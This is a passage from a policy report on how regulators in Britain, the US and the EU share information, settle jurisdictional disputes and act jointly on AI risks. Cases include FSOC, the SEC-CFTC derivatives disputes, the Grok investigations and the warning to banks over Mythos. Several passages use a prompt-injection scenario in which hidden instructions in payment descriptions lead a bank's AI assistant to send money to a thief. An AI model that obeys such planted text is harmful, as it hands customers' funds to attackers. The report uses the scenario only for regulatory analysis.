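The report goes no further than the developer, the only organisation that knows which other companies use the updated model. A hospital's assistant built on that model might follow hidden instructions in a patient's letter just as readily. If the developer quietly fixes the model, the hospital may never learn that it was exposed, and its regulator won't know to check whether anyone was harmed.

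New York's law probably would not help, since a few stolen transfers fall far below its thresholds. The incident might not be serious enough for the EU's reporting duty either. Even if it were, the report would go to Brussels, and the FCA would not automatically see it.

The FCA could still publish a warning under existing law about hidden instructions in payment descriptions, without naming the bank or the developer. Other banks could then test their own assistants. But a hospital might not read a warning about payments, or realise that letters carry the same risk.

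### What would settle the question

Regulators could find out how well their information-sharing gateways work by rehearsing this incident. The DRCF's members could give the bank's report to one FCA supervisor, without warning the other regulators, and check a week later which of them had heard about it. The rehearsal should include a health regulator, because sharing information outside the forum is harder than sharing it between members.

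They could also publish how often they ask each other for information about AI, how long the answers take, and why they refuse requests. If they mostly refuse on legal grounds, Parliament should widen the gateways. If regulators rarely ask, wider gateways will do little, and the forum needs to change its members' habits. If regulators ask but nobody has the information, developers should have to report faults well below New York's threshold of fifty casualties.

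## Who decides when regulators' powers or aims conflict

Regulators may share everything they know and still disagree about how to act on it. Two regulators may claim the same matter, or each may leave it to the other. They may also accept each other's role while the laws they enforce place conflicting demands on a company.

A bank's AI assistant could cause all of these conflicts. Poor savings advice could bring cases from both the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). If the assistant searches the web for insurance, Ofcom might treat it as a financial product and leave it to the FCA, while the FCA treats it as a search engine and leaves it to Ofcom. The FCA might also want the bank to keep a full record of what the assistant did, while the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wants the bank to delete customers' personal data once the bank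 no longer needs it.

Someone has to decide which regulator is responsible when two claim the same matter, and notice when both neglect one. Choosing a regulator doesn't help much when their laws contradict each other, because each regulator may be right about its own law. Someone then has to choose between the two laws' aims or find a way to meet both.

### The American council's dispute procedure

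The Dodd-Frank Act gave the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) a formal way to handle disputes between its members. Section 119 of the Act, as it stands in the U.S. Code, works like this:

1. One member agency must have a dispute with another over which of them has jurisdiction over a particular company, activity or product. Companies cannot start the procedure, and some consumer protection disputes have a separate one.
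2. The agencies must try in good faith to settle the dispute themselves, and FSOC must find that they cannot.
3. An agency that wants FSOC's help tells the other side, waits at least 14 days and then asks in writing.
4. FSOC considers information from each agency. It must either side entirely with one of them or work out a compromise, within a "reasonable time".
5. Two-thirds of the voting members then in office must approve a written recommendation that gives reasons.
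6. The agencies in the dispute can ignore the recommendation.

The section 119 procedure suits disputes in which agencies claim jurisdiction over the same matter. An agency that would rather avoid a matter has little reason to start a dispute about it. Section 119 also does not cover disagreements between agencies that accept each other's jurisdiction but want different things from the same bank.

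No agency had used the section 119 procedure by November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). FSOC must list any section 119 recommendations in its annual report, and the account of its activities in the report approved in December 2025 mentions none.

The Congressional Research Service describes the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) as collegial and finds no public sign that its members have disagreed there about jurisdiction. One explanation is that the council works well enough for members to settle their differences early. But the Service adds that the Treasury Secretary may have gained more control over the other agencies, or that presidents tend to appoint like-minded people to run them. It also notes that since 2020 smaller groups of members have worked outside FSOC on several shared problems, including stablecoins,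 a type of digital currency.

In July 2015 the derivatives regulator approved a new product over the securities regulator's objection (Morgan Lewis, 2015). Both agencies were members of FSOC and they disagreed about jurisdiction over a financial product, so section 119 covered their dispute. The section's procedure probably offered the securities regulator too little, since the derivatives regulator could have ignored the result.

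### Fifty years of argument over derivatives

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates shares, bonds and other securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now, and many other derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or the weather. Both agencies can plausibly claim authority over a derivative based on a share price.

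Hoffman, in *Decreasing the Costs of Jurisdictional Gridlock*, traces the conflict between the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to a 1974 Act that gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over some instruments that might also be securities. The SEC later allowed trading in options on certificates backed by government-guaranteed mortgages. The Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange, challenged this in court, which set aside the SEC's approval in 1982 because Congress had given the CFTC jurisdiction over such contracts, according to a Justice Department brief.

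While that case was under way, the chairmen of the two agencies negotiated the Shad-Johnson Accord, which Congress wrote into law. It gave the SEC authority over options on securities and the CFTC authority over futures on broad stock indexes. The Accord settled the hardest part of the dispute, over futures on single shares and narrow indexes, with a ban that the SEC described to Congress in 1999.

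The Accord worked until exchanges invented products it didn't clearly cover. In 1989 the SEC approved "index participations", which tracked a basket of shares but also resembled futures. Futures exchanges sued again, and the Seventh Circuit again sided with them in *Chicago Mercantile Exchange v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1989).

In April 2000 the GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the problems with the Accord in *CFTC and SEC* (2000). That December, Congress replaced the ban with joint regulation, so exchanges could sell futures on single shares if they followed both agencies' rules. By 2023 nobody in the United States traded them, according to Jones Day's *SEC Rebuked for Failing to Explain Why It Declined to Regulate* (2023). Weak demand may be part of the reason, but having to answer to two regulators likely contributed.

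Congress tried a different method in 2010. Section 718 of the Dodd-Frank Act, also in the U.S. Code, sets deadlines for deciding what a new derivative is:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An agency that thinks a new product may fall under both tells the other | 5 business days, unless the exchange has already told both |
| Either agency asks the other to decide whether the product falls under that other agency's law | 21 days after notice |
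| The agency answers, with reasons | 120 days after the request |
| The agency that asked can challenge the answer in a federal appeals court | 60 days after the answer |

The court must hear the case quickly and may not defer to either agency. A challenge suspends the agency's answer until the court rules. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the CFTC stops its own review of the product while it waits for an answer, so neither agency can settle the dispute by approving the product first.

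This procedure is much stronger than section 119 because it ends with a decision that both agencies must accept. But if each agency uses all the time it is allowed, almost seven months can pass before the court receives the case. An AI developer might have updated its model several times by then.

The courts can also act when a regulator declines to intervene. In 2020 the SEC issued an order that let an exchange sell a volatility product as an ordinary future, outside the joint rules. A rival futures exchange challenged the order, and in July 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the SEC hadn't properly explained its decision, Jones Day reports. A customer who received poor advice from an AI agent would also have a reason to challenge a regulator's restraint but, unlike the rival exchange, could rarely afford to.

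The two agencies are now on unusually good terms. In March 2026 their chairmen signed a memorandum of understanding that replaces a 2018 memorandum and rejects a "turf war" mentality. Each agency will try to warn the other before doing something that affects the other's work. Their staff should talk at the start of an investigation that might involve both agencies, partly so that a company doesn't receive conflicting orders. In June the agencies asked in the Federal Register (2026) for comments on how to draw clearer lines around new products, including contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. They also asked whether a company could sometimes satisfy both agencies without following two full sets of rules.

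The memorandum creates no binding duties and doesn't change either agency's jurisdiction. Either agency can end it on 30 days' notice. President Trump chose both chairmen who signed it, so the agreement may not survive a change of leadership.

Congress could decide which regulator is responsible for what, but it has struggled to do so for cryptocurrencies. The Clarity Act would have divided oversight of digital assets between the SEC and the CFTC, a question that was still politically central in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto Market Regulation Is Running Out of Time at the Finish Line* (2026). CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 49 to 50 on advancing the bill on 15 September, short of the 60 votes it needed. The Congressional Research Service had already cited the growth of the crypto industry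 as an example of the gaps that FSOC was meant to prevent.

The American experience with derivatives suggests that informal agreements between regulators work well for products they already know. When new products appear, regulators disagree again about who has authority, and a court or legislature has to decide. General-purpose AI will probably cause these disputes more often than derivatives did, because companies keep finding new uses for the same model.

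### Britain's approach: consult, then decide

British regulators have no equivalent of section 119. They usually talk to each other, and the regulator using its powers decides.

In May 2021 the CMA and the ICO published a joint statement on competition and data protection in digital markets. They argued that their aims mostly support each other. If people can choose between services, for example, companies have a reason to compete on privacy.

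The regulators also admitted two tensions. A competition regulator may want a large company to share data with its rivals, which could put people's privacy at risk. The company may use data protection as an excuse not to give rivals data that it moves freely between its own products. The regulators rejected the idea that sharing data within a large company is automatically acceptable and sharing it with other companies is not. They promised to work through such conflicts case by case, but they did not say who would decide if they still disagreed.

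Their main test, already under way, was Google's plan to replace third-party cookies in its Chrome browser with a set of tools called the Privacy Sandbox. Third-party cookies are small files that let advertisers follow people from one website to another. The ICO wanted less tracking, while the CMA worried that rival advertising companies would lose their data and Google would keep what it collected through its own services, such as Search and YouTube.

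The CMA opened an investigation in January 2021 and accepted legally binding commitments from Google in February 2022. Google agreed to design the tools with both privacy and competition in mind, and not to favour its own advertising business. It also agreed to give the CMA at least 60 days' notice before removing the cookies, so that the CMA had time to object. The CMA worked with the ICO on the privacy questions throughout.

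In July 2024 Google dropped its plan to remove the cookies and said it would ask users to choose instead. In April 2025 it also dropped the separate prompt for that choice. The CMA released Google from its commitments that October because it no longer had the competition concerns that had led to them.

The regulators worked together for more than four years without openly quarrelling, which is good evidence that consultation can work on a difficult technical question. But the conflict ended because Google changed its plan. That removed the CMA's concern, while the ICO, which had said in 2024 that it was disappointed, lost the privacy improvement it had hoped for. The case therefore doesn't show what the two regulators would have done if Google had kept to its plan and they had disagreed about the result.

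The CMA also had the stronger position because the commitments came from its investigation under competition law, so it decided whether to accept them and when to end them. In Britain, the regulator that opens a case usually decides its outcome, though this can change if another regulator opens its own case.

Parliament has since made some of this consultation a legal duty. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA designate very powerful digital companies and set rules for how they behave. The CMA must consult the ICO, the FCA, Ofcom or the Bank of England before using these powers in a way that is likely to hamper that regulator's work, but it doesn't have to follow the advice.

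The duty helps only when the CMA is using those powers. When it designated Google's search business in October 2025, it included the AI summaries in search results but left out Google's Gemini assistant. A dispute about a bank's assistant would normally fall outside the duty.

Ofcom must consult the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, when it writes codes of practice under the Online Safety Act. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead requires the Commissioner to consider innovation and competition in its own work, so that it weighs them against privacy before another regulator objects. This could prevent some conflicts, though critics may fear that it also weakens the protection of privacy.

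### The EU court's ruling on Meta

The EU's highest court has gone further and explained what a regulator must do when its case depends on another regulator's law.

In 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, ordered Facebook to stop combining users' Facebook data with data from its other services and outside websites unless users freely agreed. The authority ruled that Facebook was abusing its dominant position, partly because its terms broke the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The company, now called Meta, argued that only a data protection authority could decide whether its terms broke the GDPR.

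In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (July 2023), the Court of Justice held that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs that finding to establish an abuse of dominance. The finding counts only for the competition case and does not replace the work of the data protection authorities.

The competition authority must first check whether a data protection authority or the court has ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it cannot depart from that ruling on the GDPR, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.

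If the earlier ruling is unclear, or a data protection authority is already investigating, the competition authority must consult that authority and ask for its cooperation. It must also do so if nobody is investigating but the competition authority believes the company has broken the GDPR. The authority it consults may be in another country, since the GDPR usually gives the lead to the authority in the country where a company has its main European office, which for Meta is Ireland.

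The data protection authority must reply within a reasonable time. If it does not reply, or does not object, the competition authority can continue. The Bundeskartellamt had contacted the German and Irish authorities, and none had objected.

This is the most useful rule described here for matters that each regulator might leave to the other. The regulator that wants to act must consult the other, but the other can't block the case by staying silent. The rule's main weakness is that the court didn't say how many days the other regulator has to reply. The court based the duty to consult on a general principle that EU countries' authorities must cooperate sincerely, which suggests that other regulators could follow the same steps. But the ruling concerned only competition authorities and the GDPR, and it doesn't bind regulators in Britain.

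The process was also slow. The Bundeskartellamt closed the case in October 2024, after Meta had changed how it let users control their data. That was more than five years after the original order.

### How long to keep an agent's logs

An AI agent's log records what the agent did and why, so investigators need it when something goes wrong. It may include the customer's request, the information the agent read, the systems it used and the payments it prepared. But a bank assistant's log could also reveal a customer's debts, illnesses or religion, because these can show up in payments.

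Companies have already faced contradictory demands about records of users' conversations. In May 2025 an American judge, hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

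Suppose the FCA wants the bank to keep complete logs for five years, but the ICO thinks 30 days is enough for most of them. Each method would handle the conflict differently.

| Method | Who would decide | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| FSOC's section 119 | Nobody, because neither regulator disputes the other's jurisdiction | The bank still faces both demands |
| Section 718's test for new products | One regulator, then a court | A firm answer to the wrong question, since the log is both a financial record and personal data |
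| An agreement like the SEC and CFTC's | Each regulator for itself | The regulators talk before either gives an order, but can still disagree |
| A British-style duty to consult | The regulator that is writing the rule | The FCA hears the ICO's objections, then sets the period |
| The steps in the Meta ruling | The ICO on data protection law, and the FCA on financial law | The FCA gets an answer or can go ahead, but the two laws may still conflict |

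The duty to consult looks most promising for logs, provided the consultation produces a written rule. Data protection law allows a company to keep personal data when another law requires it to. If the FCA set a clear and justified period, the bank could follow it with much less fear of the ICO. The bank is in the worst position when the FCA says only that good records are important, because it has to guess how much to keep to satisfy the FCA without keeping too much for the ICO.

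The EU's AI Act sets a default rule and says which law can override it. Companies that use high-risk AI systems, such as systems that judge whether people can repay a loan, will have to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, says otherwise. Companies may still disagree about when that exception applies.

The FCA and the ICO could also set different retention periods for different parts of the log. The bank might keep a list of the agent's actions, with times and the model version, for several years. It could delete the full text much sooner, unless a customer complained or the bank noticed something odd.

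Even this compromise can lose evidence, such as a payment description in which a thief hid instructions for the assistant. If the bank deletes that text after 30 days and a customer notices the missing money after 40, the bank may know what the assistant did but not why. How long banks should keep the text depends partly on how long customers take to notice a problem, which banks can measure from past complaints.

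### What would settle the question

The FCA and the ICO could try to agree on a retention period for agents' logs and publish it within 120 days, the limit that American agencies have for answering each other about a new derivative. The deadline is realistic, since some joint answers from the British regulators' AI and Digital Hub took less time. If both regulators stood by their answer when a bank that had followed it later came under investigation, consultation would be enough for this sort of conflict. Parliament would have a good reason to name somebody to decide if the regulators missed the deadline or only repeated what each law says.

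Regulators could measure rival claims by publishing how often two of them open cases about the same AI product. They could also publish how often one refers a complaint to another that then declines it, but a regulator's own figures may not show what happened after it passed a case on. To find neglected complaints, someone independent would have to follow a sample from start to finish.

Many companies complain about contradictory rules in general terms, so an auditor could ask them, in confidence, for the instructions they received from each regulator and what they did in response. If few could show a real contradiction, there would be little need for a new tie-breaker. If many had quietly dropped a product or a safety measure because they couldn't satisfy two regulators, there would be a serious problem despite the lack of formal disputes.

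## Whether separate regulators can act together

Regulators that have shared what they know and agreed who is responsible still have to get a company to change something. Joint action takes several forms, which differ mainly in how much independence each regulator gives up:

- Joint guidance is advice that several regulators publish together. No company has to obey it.
- In parallel investigations, each regulator opens its own case about the same events under its own law.
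- A shared remedy is one set of changes that satisfies every regulator involved.
- A binding collective decision is one that regulators take together, usually by vote, and that applies even if some of them disagreed.

In the case of the thief who hides instructions in payment descriptions, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) could publish a joint warning within days. Each could also investigate the bank, which would take months. They might then agree on one fix, such as stopping the assistant from reading payment descriptions. But if they disagreed, no British body could vote to impose a fix on behalf of both.

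American financial regulators have a body that can make some decisions by vote, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). Its main tools are putting a company under closer supervision and recommending that a member regulator adopt a stricter rule.

### Four designations, all reversed

FSOC can designate a nonbank financial company, which places it under the Federal Reserve's supervision and stricter financial rules. The Dodd-Frank Act allows this if the company's financial distress could threaten the country's financial stability, or if its activities could, for example because of their size, concentration or links to other firms. Designation takes a two-thirds vote, so the other members can overrule the regulator that knows the company best.

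FSOC designated the insurer AIG and General Electric's finance arm, GE Capital, in July 2013. It added the insurers Prudential that September and MetLife in December 2014. The council voted nine to one to designate MetLife, with its independent insurance expert dissenting. The final stage of MetLife's review alone took about 17 months.

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal district court cancelled its designation. FSOC lists the court's three reasons in its December 2025 minutes:

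1. FSOC had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into serious financial trouble. Its own 2012 guidance had suggested that it would look at a company's vulnerability, but it simply assumed the trouble and asked what would follow.
2. It had not properly specified or measured how MetLife's trouble would endanger the financial system. It described losses spreading to other firms without showing that they would be large enough to do serious damage.
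3. It had not considered what designation would cost MetLife.

The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018. FSOC removed the other three designations itself: GE Capital's in June 2016, AIG's in September 2017 and Prudential's in October 2018. It has not designated a nonbank company under this power since.

GE Capital is the best evidence that designation can work. It sold most of its lending businesses, and FSOC concluded that its failure would no longer threaten the financial system. General Electric also had commercial reasons for the sales, so designation was probably only part of the reason for them.

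FSOC has changed its guidance on designation repeatedly. The changes in the table come from its December 2025 and March 2026 minutes.

| Guidance | Tries to deal with risky activities across the market first | Weighs costs and benefits, and the likelihood of distress | How serious the threat must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Yes | Yes | Could severely damage the wider economy |
| 2023 | Not as a priority | No | Could substantially impair the financial system's support for the economy |
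| March 2026 proposal | Yes | Yes | Could severely damage the wider economy |

The 2026 proposal also adds an "off-ramp". Before designating a company, FSOC would tell it or its regulators what they could do to reduce the danger. This is sensible because a company may prefer fixing a problem quickly to spending years in court.

Several members would like to use the power rarely or not at all. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, agreed that the bar should be very high. Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), called designation ill-advised. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, who had helped MetLife during its 2014 review, described the government's conduct as one of the worst abuses of power he had seen in his career. Lise Kruse, who represents state bank regulators, asked for a process that would last. Her request seems fair, since the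 two earlier versions of the guidance lasted about four years and just over two years before FSOC moved to replace them.

An AI council that wanted to restrict a particular model would face a harder version of the MetLife problem. FSOC could study an insurer's accounts and the history of financial crises. Nobody has comparable records for a model that might help someone attack a power grid, so any estimate of how likely such an attack is would be easy to challenge. Congress could reduce this difficulty by stating in the law how much evidence the council needs and which costs it must weigh. The council should also avoid promising more analysis in its guidance than it can deliver, since the court held FSOC to its own guidance.

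### How far FSOC moved the SEC on money market funds

Under section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act, FSOC can instead ask a member regulator to change its rules. It can do so when a financial activity could spread serious problems between firms or markets. FSOC first consults the regulator and asks for public comments on a draft. After FSOC issues the final recommendation, the regulator has 90 days to adopt the standard, adopt a similar one that FSOC accepts, or explain in writing why it will do neither.

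The main test of section 120 concerned money market funds, which invest customers' cash in short-term debt. Many investors treated them like bank accounts because the funds kept the price of each share at one dollar. In September 2008, a fund that held debt from the failed bank Lehman Brothers could no longer maintain that price, and its shares fell to 97 cents. Investors rushed to withdraw money from similar funds, and the Treasury had to guarantee them to stop the run.

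The SEC tightened its rules for money market funds in 2010, but its chair, Mary Schapiro, wanted to go further. In August 2012 she announced that three of the five commissioners would not support her plan. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner then urged the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) to use section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act, and suggested that it consider designating funds if the SEC still did not act.

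In November 2012 FSOC published a draft recommendation with three options. Funds could let their share prices rise and fall with the value of their investments, or keep their fixed price and hold one of two sizes of buffer against losses, alongside other safeguards. FSOC said it did not expect to issue a final recommendation if the SEC made meaningful reforms first.

The SEC proposed its own rule in June 2013 and adopted it in July 2014. The rule required floating prices, but only for funds that served institutions and held company or municipal debt. Funds for ordinary savers and funds that held government debt could keep the one-dollar price. The SEC let funds charge fees or suspend withdrawals in a crisis instead of requiring a buffer. FSOC never issued its recommendation, so the SEC never had to comply or explain.

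FSOC's threat probably helped, because the commission had blocked a reform in August 2012 and proposed one ten months later. But by then the SEC's economists had also finished a study that the three reluctant commissioners had asked for, and the commission had a new chair. The final rule was also narrower than FSOC's options. At most, one can reasonably conclude that FSOC made it harder for the SEC to do nothing but left it mostly free to choose what to do.

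Even after the reform, investors pulled money out of the same kinds of funds in March 2020, and the Federal Reserve had to step in. In 2023 the SEC removed the funds' power to suspend withdrawals, which had given investors a reason to leave before a suspension began.

Section 120 would be little help with AI developers, because a regulator can adopt a recommended standard only for companies it already regulates.

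### Two British investigations of Grok

In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. Many of the images appeared on Musk's social network X, where Grok has an account that answers users' posts. The case gave two members of Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) a reason to act at the same time against the same group of companies.

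| | Ofcom | ICO |
|---|---|---|
| First contacted the companies | 5 January | By 7 January |
| Opened a formal investigation | 12 January | 3 February |
| Companies under investigation | X | X and xAI |
| Law | Online Safety Act | Data protection law |
| Main question | Did X assess the risk of illegal images, limit their spread and take them down? | Did the companies use people's data lawfully and build proper safeguards into Grok? |
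| Largest possible fine | £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

X reacted before either regulator had reached a decision. In an update on 15 January, Ofcom (2026) noted that X said it had introduced measures to stop people using the Grok account to make intimate images. Other countries were also investigating by then or began soon afterwards, and press coverage was intense, so nobody can tell how much of this response was due to Ofcom.

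Ofcom could not investigate everything Grok did. The Online Safety Act covers X because X's users share content with each other, but xAI also offers Grok as a separate product. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act generally does not cover an image that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet, unless the image is pornographic. Even then, the Act only requires the provider to keep children from seeing it. Ofcom could therefore investigate whether the separate Grok service checked its users' ages, but not whether it was creating illegal images.

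The ICO's investigation covers some of what Ofcom's cannot. The ICO (2026) said it would examine the legal basis, design choices and safeguards behind Grok's development and use. This is one of the few times an existing British regulator has formally investigated how a developer built its model. But the ICO's powers depend on personal data. If somebody used the separate service to make a sexual image of a child who does not exist, the image might contain no real person's data, and Ofcom could not act against the service for creating it either. The police could pursue the user, because possessing such an image is a crime, but that does not give either regulator the power to make xAI prevent more of these images from being made.

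By their own accounts, Ofcom and the ICO were in close contact about Grok. They announced their next steps on the same day, 3 February, and each referred to the other's investigation. The ICO also cited the DRCF as a place where they coordinate their work on privacy and online safety. This suggests that each knew what the other was doing and tried not to contradict it. But they did not open a joint case or announce joint demands, and each will decide separately whether the companies broke the law.

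Privacy regulators also acted together across borders. RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X's data processing regarding Grok AI* (2026) describes a joint statement by 61 data protection authorities on 23 February. The statement is a good example of joint guidance. The regulators could agree on a text within weeks because none of them had to change its own law or give up a case.

Both British investigations were still open in October. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator had used its legal powers to gather a large amount of evidence but had not issued even a provisional finding. It had discovered that some users could see pornography on X without proving they were adults, and X fixed this immediately. Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. It then set aside its questions about protecting children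 from harmful content, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content.

Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that the ICO chose 11 developers for closer informal supervision in 2025, but paused that work with xAI when it opened its formal investigation into Grok. By October the other ten, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had made or promised changes such as clearer information about how they use people's data. The formal investigation had not yet produced a result. Comparing the two approaches is not entirely fair, because the allegations about Grok were much more serious and a formal case has to give the company a chance to defend itself.

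Parliament acted on the gap in Ofcom's powers fairly quickly. In April the minister Sarah Jones told MPs that the government was taking a power to extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots not already covered. Chatbots such as Grok would then have to remove illegal intimate images proactively or face enforcement by Ofcom, according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The bill became law on 29 April, MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports. But the government was still expected to make the change through secondary legislation, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*.

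Ofcom also wants to be able to act sooner. At present it can ask a court to block a service or cut off its payments and advertising, but even a temporary order requires evidence that the service is probably breaking the law. In *Online Safety Act*, an October letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) suggested a new power for Ofcom to order interim steps itself in urgent cases, with safeguards. This power would be useful for AI because a model can produce an enormous number of harmful images in the months an investigation takes. But it would belong only to Ofcom, under one law, and the ICO would still have to reach its own decision about the same safeguards.

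### The warning to banks about Mythos

The financial authorities moved much faster when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that it would not release the model to the public and that a small group of companies would first use it to find and repair flaws, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

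That same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell called the heads of some of the largest American banks to a meeting at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) names the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. JPMorgan's chief executive could not attend, but the bank was already part of Project Glasswing. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the danger from Mythos and similar models and were preparing their defences.

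Bessent chairs FSOC and Powell sat on it, but they did not need an FSOC vote to hold a meeting. Authorities in other countries also relied on meetings. The Bank of Canada met the country's big banks on 10 April, and the Bank of England planned to meet senior bankers and insurers. The Bank of England's governor also asked Anthropic to brief members of the Financial Stability Board on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's defences, and Anthropic agreed, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026).

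The American meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. The article argues that if a bank later suffers an attack, its shareholders or a regulator may say that it ignored a warning from the country's two most senior financial officials, and nobody will be able to show exactly what the warning was.

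The article proposes joint guidance from the financial regulators and the federal cybersecurity agency on how to run such meetings. The guidance would set out what kind of danger justifies a meeting and who must attend, including large energy and health organisations. The agencies would give attendees a confidential written summary, and each organisation would have to send it to its board's risk committee and record its response. The article accepts that officials may speak more freely without a record, because lawyers can demand documents in court and written advice limits what regulators can do later. But it argues that the banks' lawyers will work out their own versions of the warning anyway, and that regulators cannot correct these without seeing them.

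This seems right, and a written summary would also help organisations that were not at the meeting. A hospital may use the same operating system as Citigroup, but the hospital's regulator would have learned about the meeting from the news.

Britain's authorities did put their advice in writing. On 15 May the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury warned that the best AI models could already outperform a skilled hacker, faster and at lower cost. Their statement, which the FCA published, told firms to:

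- make sure that their boards understand the danger
- find and repair software flaws faster, using automation where appropriate
- keep track of software from outside suppliers, including open-source software
- limit who and what can get into their systems
- prepare to recover quickly from an attack

The statement brings together existing expectations, and a note at the end says it is not intended to introduce new ones. The FCA and the Bank of England can still enforce the rules behind those expectations. The lack of new expectations is probably why three bodies could agree on the statement in less than six weeks. But it also meant that banks had no new legal duties, and a bank that was not already complying could learn only that it was further behind than it had thought.

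The most important restriction in the episode came from the developer. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". No financial regulator had ordered this, and a different developer might not have agreed.

Later warnings were stronger but still mostly requests for action. In *When machines attack*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Yong (2026) called the most advanced models a game changer for cyber threats but noted that they also help defenders find flaws and respond to attacks. In his August letter to the G20, Andrew Bailey asked firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption. He also warned that G20 countries lack systems to manage the deployment of advanced models, according to Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability,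 watchdog says* (2026).

Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reports that by December some people in Europe were losing patience and calling for authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to do something about big technology companies that are bad at repairing their software. A bank can install a repair only after the supplier has made one, so telling banks to work faster doesn't help when the supplier is slow.

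### Speed, legal force and results

| Case | Speed | Legal force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSOC's designation of MetLife | About 17 months from the final stage of review to designation | Binding on MetLife | A court cancelled it 15 months later |
| FSOC and money market funds | 20 months from FSOC's draft to the SEC's rule | FSOC's draft did not bind the SEC; the SEC's rule bound the funds | A narrower reform than FSOC's options |
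| Ofcom, the ICO and Grok | Formal cases within about a month of first contact; both still open in October | Each regulator can fine the companies and order changes under its own law | X changed Grok within days; no finding yet |
| Financial authorities and Mythos | Meeting on the day of Anthropic's announcement; British statement after about five weeks | No new duties | Banks received warnings; nobody has published evidence of how much safer they became |

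The quickest joint action had the least legal force. This is partly unavoidable, because an order that can cost a company billions of dollars needs evidence and a fair hearing, while a warning does not. Regulators facing a fast-moving AI danger will therefore usually start with a meeting or a statement. Whether that is enough depends on the companies' willingness to cooperate. Banks had good reason to protect themselves from hackers, and Anthropic had already chosen to hold Mythos back, but MetLife had good reason to fight and won.

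None of the four cases includes a shared remedy. The Grok case offers the best opportunity for one, because a safeguard that stopped the model from undressing real people could satisfy the ICO's concern about personal data and much of Ofcom's concern about illegal images. The two regulators could agree on the safeguard and each write it into its own order. If they don't, X may have to prove twice that its filter works, using a different test for each regulator.

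It is not clear that a binding vote would have worked better. In the Grok case, a council of Ofcom and the ICO could have settled a disagreement about the safeguard, but there is no sign that they disagreed. Gathering evidence and following each law's procedure slowed them down, and the scope of those laws limited what they could do. FSOC's long reviews suggest that a vote removes neither problem.

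### Evidence to look for

The Grok investigations should provide the best evidence once they end. If Ofcom and the ICO both find that the companies broke the law, comparing their orders would show whether one set of changes could satisfy both. The regulators could also publish how often they asked X for the same information, which would show how much duplicated work a joint investigation might have avoided. If they find nothing wrong, it will be more useful to look at how long they took to decide.

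Regulators could test whether they can act together by running an exercise. The members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) and a health regulator could each draft the order they would send to the companies involved if a widely used model had a particular fault, without seeing one another's drafts. An engineer could then check whether the companies could comply with all of the orders. If the orders conflict but the regulators can agree on a single version within two weeks, a voluntary forum is probably good enough for shared remedies. If they can't agree, Parliament should consider giving someone the power to decide between the orders. If the drafts are mostly addressed to banks and hospitals because none of the regulators can send an order to the developer, a vote among the same regulators won't help.

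To assess the effect of the Mythos warning, bank supervisors could measure how long banks took to repair serious software flaws before and after April 2026, and publish the averages without naming any bank. Comparing the banks at the Treasury meeting with other large banks would be only a rough guide, because the others could have read about the meeting in the news three days later. But if repair times barely changed in either group, regulators would know that warning banks was not enough, and could set a deadline for repairs.

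## Risks that belong to no existing regulator

A deadline for repairing software helps protect a bank from AI models that are good at hacking, but it doesn't change the models. Hacking ability is a model-level risk, a danger that comes from what a model can do or how it behaves, whatever sector uses it. A model that can help someone make a dangerous virus can do so in a bank's app or on a student's laptop, and the bank's supervisor has no more reason than anyone else to check for that ability.

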